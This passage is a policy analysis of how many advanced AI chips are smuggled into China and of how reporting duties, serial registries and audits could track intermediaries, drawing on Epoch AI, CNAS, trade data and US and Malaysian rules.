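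Some smuggling from 2025 may also not have surfaced when Epoch AI made its list, because cases can take a long time to become public. BIS stopped shipments to Supermicro's Southeast Asian buyer long before prosecutors announced charges. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a much larger allegation, published since then by The Information, a technology news site. Citing two people who know Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, the site reported that she helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China.

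Some of those chips may be the ones missing from Megaspeed, and some may have moved after 2025. But even if they include all 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, up to 190,000 could be new, which is more than the 157,000 on the original list. That would bring the total to as many as about 347,000 alleged chips, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for all smuggled chips, detected or not. Either most smuggling has now been reported, the allegation is exaggerated, or the true total is higher than the median.

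### Counting sellers

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells, so it doesn't need a detection rate. The method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The vendor numbers come mostly from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11. Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 vendors, assuming that the true number could be half or double the Journal's figure. For sales per vendor, they used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or about 204 to 12,000 a year.

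| | Vendors | Chips per vendor per year | Chips sold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of both ranges | 38 | 204 | 7,800 |
| Middle of both ranges | 75 | 1,560 | 117,000 |
| High end of both ranges | 150 | 12,000 | 1,800,000 |

The middle row uses geometric midpoints, the square root of the product of the low and high figures, which suit ranges this wide. The high estimate is about four times the low one for the number of vendors, but about 59 times for sales per vendor. Better information about what a typical vendor sells would therefore improve the estimate far more than a better count of vendors.

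The result also depends on whether vendors' sales rise and fall together. If sales were independent, high sales at some vendors would partly offset low sales at others, as random reporting errors do, but an error in a single average applied to every vendor would not cancel out. Epoch AI assumed a middle case, in which vendors share good and bad years but also differ individually.

For 2025, the study widened its estimate of the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when US restrictions on the H20 increased demand for smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported that sellers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, including nearly $400 million by one company, Gate of the Era.

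Some smuggled chips never reach an open seller because the company that wants them arranges the smuggling itself. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors or brokers, with a range of 57% to 96%, and scales up its total to account for the rest. The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Online advertisements are weak evidence of sales. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If all 132 listings had the average stock for their type, the total would be about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). But only some sellers gave a number, several brokers may advertise the same chips, and some listings are probably fake.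 The largest deals, however, are unlikely to appear online. Grunewald and Fist call these figures "patchy and likely unreliable" and use them mainly to show that a market exists.

### Averaging the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging their random draws. It gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments include specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is much closer to the resale figure because both sets of results have a long upper tail.

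Suppose two independent estimates are each equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million. The nine possible pairs are equally likely, and their averages, in thousands, are 200, 350, 350, 500, 800, 800, 950, 950 and 1,400. The median of these averages is 800,000, although each estimate has a median of 500,000. Averaging also cuts the chance of the highest value from one in three to one in nine, so the range looks narrower.

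That narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. An analyst who wasn't sure which method to trust could instead draw each result from one estimate or the other. The median would then lie between 530,000 and 700,000, and the range would be about as wide as those of the separate estimates. This approach seems safer, since five of the study's 12 diversion cases also appear in its table of resale evidence.

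Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total is higher than 300,000, which is somewhat too confident given its own results. If the total is equally likely to fall above or below the 90% range, the combined estimate gives about a 5% chance that it is below 290,000.

### Estimates with shared inputs

The main earlier estimates come from Grunewald and Fist, who covered 2024, and from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which added 2025. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets.

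| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | Grunewald and Fist: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54% higher in computing power.

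This agreement is weak confirmation because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and general range of sales per vendor from the same paper. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and the two later ones also use the Supermicro charges and the Financial Times report. If the Wall Street Journal's count of vendors was badly wrong, the error would affect all three estimates.

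ChinaTalk did have a more independent check. A colleague estimated China's total computing power from what its AI models would need, without consulting the count of chips, and both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This match is very weak evidence about smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only 16% of that total. Without them, the total would be about 2.35 million, still well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

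Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Importers have less reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since selling restricted American chips is legal in China. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 85,000 chips. The gap is evidence of large-scale smuggling, though honest differences in how the two countries record goods could explain part of it, and it covers only one route.

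Seizures are a much less reliable guide to the size of the trade. In October 2026, Malaysian customs linked one network to at least five cases and more than $25 million of seized goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* (2026). That amount is less than 1% of the gap in the trade figures, although the two cover different periods.

### The overlap between two lists

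Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate hidden smuggling schemes from two lists of known ones:

total schemes = schemes on list A × schemes on list B ÷ schemes on both

Suppose prosecutors know of 20 schemes and journalists know of 15, with six on both lists. Prosecutors have found six of the journalists' 15, or 40%. If they have also found 40% of all schemes, their 20 schemes are 40% of a total of 50. The two lists contain 29 different schemes, so 21 would be on neither list.

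The method requires each side to find schemes independently, but in practice reporters and investigators follow each other's work through indictments and newspapers. Suppose the journalists still list 15 schemes, but ten of them are on the prosecutors' list because reporters followed the court cases. The formula now gives a total of 30, so only five schemes seem to be hidden, even though the true number hasn't changed. Large schemes cause a similar underestimate even when neither side copies the other, because both are more likely to notice them.

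Epoch AI doesn't use this method, and its tables show why it would fail. They list 12 cases on the diversion side and six named sellers on the resale side. Five appear on both because the same news reports described how the sellers got the chips and how they sold them. The formula would treat these matches as independent discoveries and give a total of 14 schemes (12 × 6 ÷ 5), which would mean that investigators and reporters had found nearly all of them.

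Lists that cover different places produce the opposite error. American prosecutors mostly find schemes with a link to the United States, while a reporter in Shenzhen finds local shops, so the overlap may be too small and the estimate too high. Matching entries across lists is also difficult, because many sellers appear only under names such as "William" and "Mike". Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times report were also in the Supermicro case. In the original example, missing one of the six matches would raise the estimated total from 50 to 60.

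### What sellers and officials say

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported a much lower figure. Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. One of them said this would fill a single medium-sized data centre and wasn't a cause for concern.

The officials may have known things that outside analysts didn't, but their administration had left office that January, before most of the smuggling alleged in the Supermicro case. The figure falls within Grunewald and Fist's very wide range for 2024 but below Epoch AI's. It also conflicts with an estimate from someone in the market, the founder of a Chinese start-up, who told the Financial Times in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

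RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia responded to the Bloomberg story by saying that posting online inquiries about restricted chips doesn't amount to building a data centre, and that relying on smuggled chips is neither efficient nor cost-effective. The point about online posts is fair, and it also applies to vendor counts. The point about efficiency concerns how useful the chips are, and is little help in estimating how many there are.

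In 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as quoted in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) describes his later admission to Congress as a reversal. The admission confirms that smuggling happens but does not establish how much.

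The same is true of most official statements. David Peters, who leads export enforcement at BIS, told lawmakers, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it "a pervasive threat", according to IANS's *US lawmakers flag China’s AI chip smuggling tactics as security threat*. He cited the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, which already accounts for half of Epoch AI's alleged total, so his statement adds no separate evidence of the scale of smuggling.

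### Decisions that can use a wide range

An estimate with a wide range is still useful when the same decision is right at both ends. Grunewald and Fist supported raising BIS's annual budget from $191 million to $313 million, and calculated that penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase. That is 1.5% of their median estimate for 2024 and 12% of their lowest. The argument holds whether the true number is 17,000 or 770,000, though BIS would have to catch smugglers who can pay, and many are outside the reach of American courts.

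The estimates can't show how well export controls are working. China had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. Smuggled chips would then make up about 20% of China's computing power at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end. An official might conclude that the controls were mostly working from the low figure, or that they had largely failed from the high one. A national total also can't show whether any one company has enough chips in one place for a large training run.

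These estimates are also too imprecise to measure the effect of a new rule. If a rule cut smuggling by a quarter, from 280,000 chips a year to 210,000, both numbers would fall well within Epoch AI's range for 2025. Better enforcement could even make smuggling appear to grow, because it uncovers more cases. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro charges, even though the charges described smuggling that had already happened.

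## Designing a reporting duty that covers every intermediary

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled span a wide range, partly because most AI chip sales are not reported to any government. When a server maker sells to a distributor in the same country, or a reseller sells to a local company, the only record is the invoice that both sides keep. A government can fill this gap by requiring every intermediary to report its transfers. How much it learns will depend on who has to report, how the reports identify the goods, and whether anyone compares the reports.

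### Two errors, three designs

In the simplest design, only the seller reports each sale. In matched reporting, the buyer reports it too, so officials can compare the two reports. A serial registry lists every server by serial number under a single owner, and a transfer takes effect only when the new owner accepts it.

Suppose a server maker sells the 100 servers from the earlier example, which contain 800 B200s, to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sells them to a reseller in Malaysia, who says the end user is a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The reseller might be lying and send the servers to Shenzhen. Or everyone might be honest, but a clerk at the distributor might type 80 servers instead of 100.

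If only sellers report, a reseller can falsely name a data centre as its buyer without contradicting any other report. The server maker names the distributor, the distributor names the reseller, and the reseller names the data centre, which doesn't have to report what it received. Clerical errors are also easy to miss. If a distributor buys 100 servers and sells them all, but a clerk records only 80 sales, officials see the same figures as if 20 servers were still in the warehouse.

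Officials who compare reports will find the clerk's mistake as soon as the reseller reports receiving 100 servers, and a delivery note should show which figure is right. They can detect the lie only if the data centre must report too. If it is a real company that never ordered the servers, it won't report receiving them. But if the reseller has set up a shell company in Johor or bribed a manager there, the two false reports will match.

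A serial registry also shows which 20 servers the clerk left out, because they stay in the distributor's name. The reseller has a reason to complain, since it can't sell them until someone corrects the record. But an accomplice in Johor can accept 100 servers in the registry without ever seeing them, and the record will look complete.

| | Seller reports only | Matched reports | Serial registry |
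|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk types 80 instead of 100 | Looks like 20 servers in stock | Exposed | Exposed, with the 20 serial numbers |
| Named end user never ordered the servers | Not exposed | Exposed if the end user must report | Exposed when the end user doesn't accept them |
| Named end user is an accomplice | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed until someone finds or asks for a server |

The last row matters most because the buyer in the Supermicro case was allegedly such an accomplice, and would presumably have filed matching reports and accepted every server. A registry still helps afterwards, because officials can use the serial number of a server found in Shanghai to identify the company that last accepted it. Gigabyte at first refused to name the buyer of the GB300 rack in Shanghai, but an official with a registry could have looked up the registered owner in minutes. A registry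 would also allow the random call-ins that Avellar and Grunewald propose.

### The five-country licence and section 743.10

The United States now has a limited duty of the simplest kind. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to National Law Review (2026), the four Asian countries had regularly been among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest.

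Since November 2023, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a supplier to these countries has needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A smuggler could avoid this requirement by naming a Malaysian company as the end user, so the new rule extends it to Malaysian buyers. BIS decides each application individually, and National Law Review reports that the agency will consider how well the country's own export controls work and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement.

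Suppliers don't need this licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier complies with a new monthly reporting duty, section 743.10. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. The table shows the report's fields, as listed by National Law Review, and the checks they allow.

| Field | What an official can check | Main weakness |
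|---|---|---|
| Parties and their ultimate parents | Company registers and lists of restricted parties | The filer may be repeating what the buyer said |
| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Whether the named user has a site there | A false user fills the field as well as a true one |
| Export classification, down to the paragraph | Whether the goods are chips or servers | The filer chooses it |
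| Product name and stock code | Model and configuration | Identical servers share one code |
| TPP | Whether it fits the product | The "sparse" speed doubles it |
| Quantity | Total shipped in the month | Filers may confuse chips with servers |
| Transaction date | Customs and freight records | Sale and delivery may be weeks apart |

Officials can check some of these fields against each other. A server with eight B200s has a TPP of 288,000 (8 × 36,000). If a filer enters that TPP with a quantity of 800 for our batch of 100 servers, an official who looks up the order value will soon suspect that the filer counted chips instead of servers. But officials can't use TPP and the product name to detect that a clerk typed 80 servers instead of 100.

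Lawyers disagree about who must file the report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the duty on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) names the exporter, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) names the supplier. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) says the American recipients must report. The duty more likely falls on the supplier, because the supplier would otherwise need the licence. If the supplier and the recipients each leave the filing to the other, no report arrives and the supplier has shipped without the licence it needed.

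### What the monthly report leaves out

The biggest omission is the serial number, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked for before. The March 2026 version of *Part 743*, which contains the special reporting duties in the export regulations, requires serial numbers for high-performance computers sent to certain countries and for some thermal cameras.

The table compares those duties with section 743.10. If a report covers a period of T days and is due L days after the period ends, its entries are on average about T ÷ 2 + L days old on the due date.

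| Goods | Serial numbers | Due | Average age when due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for American-owned recipients in the five countries | No | First business day of the next month | 16 days |
| High-performance computers for certain countries | Yes | End of the next month | 45 days |
| AI chips that foundries make for "authorized" designers | No | 30 days after each reporting quarter | 76 days |
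| Thermal cameras, in exports of more than 100 to certain countries | Yes, if the camera has one | One month after each half-year | About four months |

BIS therefore gets the AI chip report sooner than the others but can do less with it. Exporters of high-performance computers also have to give the carrier and the air waybill number, which an official can compare with the airline's own records. The AI chip report has no field for either, so an official who wants to confirm a delivery must first find out who carried it.

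The rule covers later transfers. If the Malaysian subsidiary of an American company sells its servers to a Malaysian company, it needs a licence, and if it sells them to another American-owned company, the sale must be reported. However, without serial numbers, BIS can't match a resale to the original shipment. If it has reports of 100 servers entering Malaysia in January and 100 servers of the same model being sold there in June, it can't tell whether they are the same 100 servers or 200 different ones.

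A company that moves its own servers from Johor to Kuala Lumpur probably doesn't have to report the move, since US export rules define a transfer within a country as a change of end use or end user. The report also has no field for customers who rent the chips, although BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China requires licence applicants to list remote users who are based in China or seven other places, or who belong to companies from those places (Federal Register, 2026).

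The exemption for American-owned recipients covers small American companies as well as companies like Microsoft, for which it seems reasonable. Janford Realtor was a Florida company, and Hao Global was a Texas company. A smuggler could set up a similar company, open a Malaysian branch and order servers for it without a licence. BIS would at least learn the company's name from the monthly report.

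Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the exclusion for companies with an American parent "does not displace other export controls", which include the limits on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Even with perfect filing, BIS would count the chips in these countries unevenly. It would have dated shipment records for American-owned recipients, but only licences for everyone else. Licences don't show delivery, and goods shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia don't produce a US export declaration. BIS could fix this by making delivery reports a condition of every licence. It would also have to extend the reporting to more countries, because the monthly reports don't include shipments to India, through which C4ADS traced chips to China.

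### Malaysia's records

Malaysia's trade ministry took a first step on 14 July 2025, when it announced that anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moves them through Malaysia to another country, needs a permit. The ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which has a catch-all clause for goods that aren't on Malaysia's list of strategic items. An exporter who knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse such goods must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

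Advance notice gives officials time to stop a shipment, which a monthly report doesn't. In the Supermicro case, monthly reports due at the start of June 2025 would have described the alleged May shipments only after the servers had left.

Smugglers won't apply for permits, but permit records help officials rule out lawful exports, as in the case of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The permits don't record imports into Malaysia or sales between companies there.

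In November 2026 a Malaysian minister announced a further measure, disclosure of chip imports and power use. The two figures are much more useful together because officials can work out how many of the imported chips the declared power could run, then ask where the rest are.

Officials can check the electricity figure with the power company and the import figure with customs, so they don't have to rely on the reporting company for either. They would learn more by also comparing their figures with the American ones. BIS has reports and licences for chips going to Malaysia, and Malaysia has permits for chips leaving it. Together, the two governments have much of what they need for a stock balance like the one in the section on imports and installed chips.

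The United States has given Malaysia a strong reason to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. The threat could also discourage reporting, because a government that discovers missing chips may worry that Washington will treat the discovery as proof that it tolerated evasion.

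### Conflict minerals

Companies have tried to trace goods through many suppliers before. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies listed in the United States to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country, where mining has financed armed groups. An electronics company usually can't tell where its metals came from, so it sends a questionnaire to its direct suppliers, who send one to theirs, and so on until the questionnaire reaches the smelter.

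The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that only 30% of the companies that filed in 2014, the first year, could say after their initial inquiries whether their minerals came from the region. The share rose to 49% in 2015 but had reached only 53% by 2017. GAO later described the 2022 filings as similar to those of earlier years.

AI chips should be easier to trace than ore, because each chip keeps its identity, while smelters melt ore from many mines together and nobody can separate the sources afterward. But information about ore travels much like an end-user statement passing through several resellers. Each company asks only its direct supplier and has little power over anyone further away. An official who wants answers from four tiers of chip resellers should probably make each one report directly to the government rather than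 have the server maker collect everyone's answers.

The conflict-minerals rule also suggests that a reporting duty could be expensive. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which wrote the rule, expected companies to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on it at first and $207 million to $609 million a year after that. Most of the work was getting answers from suppliers and assessing them. In 2024, GAO reported finding no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, which was the reason for collecting the information.

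### Medicines

Prescription medicines are a closer precedent, because each package carries its own serial number. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to exchange electronic records whenever a package changes owner. Each company keeps its own records for six years, and there is no central database. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can trace a suspect package by asking one company after another, and each generally has to answer within one business day.

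The drug industry had ten years to prepare for the electronic system but wasn't ready when it came due in November 2023. The FDA gave everyone another year, then granted further exemptions that lasted until May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers, and November 2025 for large pharmacies. Small pharmacies got until November 2026, 13 years after Congress passed the law. A chip registry would cover far fewer companies and products, but it would probably still take more than a few months to get working.

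Europe chose a more centralised system. Since February 2019, manufacturers in most of the European Union have uploaded the serial number of each package of medicine, and pharmacists scan the package before handing it to a patient. In the early months the system produced a great many alerts, nearly all from technical problems such as missing uploads and badly configured scanners. Very few involved counterfeit medicine. Officials who start a chip registry should expect similar false alerts and avoid treating every early mismatch as smuggling.

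The American system, in which each company keeps its own records, would suit AI chips less well. Drug wholesalers and pharmacies need licences to trade, so the FDA knows who they are and can close them down, but anyone can resell an AI server. If a shell company in the middle of the chain dissolves, its records may disappear with it, leaving officials unable to trace the server past that point. To avoid this, officials would need to receive a copy of each transfer record when the transfer happens.

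### Proposals for a chip registry

Several researchers have proposed such a registry. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners as part of a system for verifying agreements on AI training, in which inspectors would check a random sample of the listed chips. The same year, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS run a registry and inspect chips at random to prevent smuggling. In both proposals, inspectors would use the registry to decide which chips to ask for, and the inspections would give owners a reason to keep their entries accurate.

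The clerical cost would be small. If five million chips a year each went through three transfers, in batches averaging 100 chips, there would be 150,000 transfers, or 300,000 reports if buyer and seller both filed. At half an hour per report and $60 an hour, companies would spend $9 million a year, or $1.80 per chip. This excludes software and the time spent checking customers, which could cost many times more, judging by the conflict-minerals rule. Even if the total reached $50 per chip, it would be under 0.2% of a $30,000 price.

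Registering servers costs less than registering individual chips, because a warehouse worker can scan the label on the outside of a server. But it is less accurate, because someone can remove the chips and leave the server in place. Having the server maker file a list of which chips went into which server partly solves this problem, provided that repair firms report replacements. An inspector still has to open and test some servers.

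Chips already sold are harder to register because some have been resold several times, and Nvidia doesn't know who owns them now. A government could ask all owners to register by a certain date, and Nvidia could withhold warranty service and software updates from unregistered chips. The unregistered chips would include diverted ones, but also many whose owners never heard of the rule, so an old chip's missing registration would be weak evidence of smuggling.

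The gap shrinks as new chips replace old ones. If the computing power sold each year is double that of the year before, one year's sales roughly equal all earlier sales combined. A registry that covered only new chips would then include

1 − 2⁻ᵏ

of all the computing power ever sold after k years, which is half after one year and seven-eighths after three. Slower growth would lengthen the wait. With medicines, the FDA could simply exempt packages that manufacturers had packed before the deadline, because old medicines expire.

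Confidentiality is a more serious objection than cost. A complete registry would show how fast each AI company is expanding, which suppliers it uses and perhaps the address of every large data centre. Competitors, foreign spies and thieves would want this information. US law already restricts what BIS can disclose about licence applications, but that doesn't protect a database from hackers.

One partial solution is for the registry to store only a cryptographic fingerprint of each transfer record, a short code calculated from the record that changes completely if even one digit of the record changes. Companies keep the details and must produce them if an investigator asks. The investigator can then confirm that nobody has altered the record since the transfer, and a hacker who breaks into the registry gets only the codes. However, officials can't search the registry for suspicious patterns,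 and a company can lose the record or refuse to hand it over.

A government registry would also remove resellers' honest reason for withholding their customers' names, because they could report to BIS without telling the distributor.

Smugglers won't register their transfers, so the servers would stay registered to the last honest owner or to the front company that bought from it. The registered company would have to explain where the servers went, but a front company with no assets may never do so. A registry would be more effective against established cloud companies and distributors, which need further deliveries and have a reputation to lose.

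### Thresholds, deadlines and false data

A minimum quantity for reporting spares small buyers, but it also lets smugglers avoid reports by keeping each order below the minimum. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to National Law Review. A smuggler with ten shell companies could have ordered about 17,000 chips a year. Adding up orders by ultimate parent would help only if officials knew that the ten companies had the same owner.

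A lower threshold of one eight-chip server would make splitting an order much less useful and would still exempt a researcher who buys a single card. The threshold should apply to a buyer's total over a year rather than to each sale. Otherwise a buyer could stay below it by taking delivery of one card at a time. Hsu's $55.6 million order from Lenovo shows that suppliers are willing to divide a purchase into several transactions.

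A short deadline makes reports more current but leaves less time to correct them. Under section 743.10, a supplier that ships servers on Monday 30 November must report them on Tuesday 1 December. A distributor with several warehouses may not have the final paperwork by then. BIS could keep the early deadline and allow corrections for another 30 days, so that officials get a quick count first and an accurate one later.

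Correcting a report is risky for a supplier, because its exemption from the licence depends on the report. A supplier that discovers in March that its January report left out 20 servers may fear that a correction would admit to 20 unlicensed exports. If BIS doesn't promise leniency for honest corrections, some suppliers will keep quiet. BIS could limit the promise to errors that a supplier reports before an investigation begins.

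The rules also have to settle who is responsible when a supplier passes on someone else's lie. A supplier that is always liable will avoid small or unfamiliar buyers, including many honest ones, while one that is never liable has no reason to check what buyers write on the form. The rules could instead hold the supplier responsible for facts it could have checked itself, such as whether the buyer's office exists, and the buyer responsible for what only the buyer knows. Lenovo might then have been liable for missing Hao Global's vacant offices, but not for being unaware of payments from China to Hsu's company.

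### Audits, foreign resellers and BIS

A reporting duty needs a right to inspect, and the best time to obtain it is before delivery. Nvidia found at Megaspeed that a customer who already has the chips can refuse to let inspectors examine its systems. A seller can put an inspection right in the sales contract and require the buyer to include the same right in any resale. The contract should give BIS that right too.

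BIS can claim authority over foreign resellers because American export rules apply to the chips wherever they go, including many chips made abroad with American technology. A&O Shearman note that the November rule kept this worldwide reach when it abolished the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. In practice, BIS can't easily search a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur or collect a fine from a company with no American assets. It can cut the company off from future supplies, but that threat matters more to a distributor that plans to stay in business than to a front company set up for one sale. To act against the front company, BIS needs the local police, customs office and courts, so Malaysia's willingness to share its records may matter more than adding another field to the American form.

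A reporting duty also requires staff to read the reports. Congress raised BIS's annual budget from $191 million to $235 million for fiscal year 2026. This is a large increase, but BIS controls many goods besides AI chips and has had only 11 export control officers to check end users abroad.

The 150,000 transfers in the registry example give an idea of the work involved. If each report has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a pair of reports doesn't match is

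1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

or about 3,000 mismatches a year. An analyst who can resolve five a day would resolve about 1,100 a year, so three analysts could handle them. Suppose that 5% of the mismatches, or 150, still need a visit, and that each visit takes an officer one week including travel. At 45 working weeks a year, that would occupy more than three of the 11 officers full time.

If the error rate were 5% instead, there would be about 14,600 mismatches. BIS would need 13 analysts to resolve them and, on the same assumptions, 16 officers for the visits, more than it has had worldwide. Barcodes, a fixed list of product names and a form that clearly separates chips from servers would reduce such errors and save BIS a good deal of staff time. Officers would also have more time to visit buyers whose reports match perfectly, because an accomplice's reports would match too.
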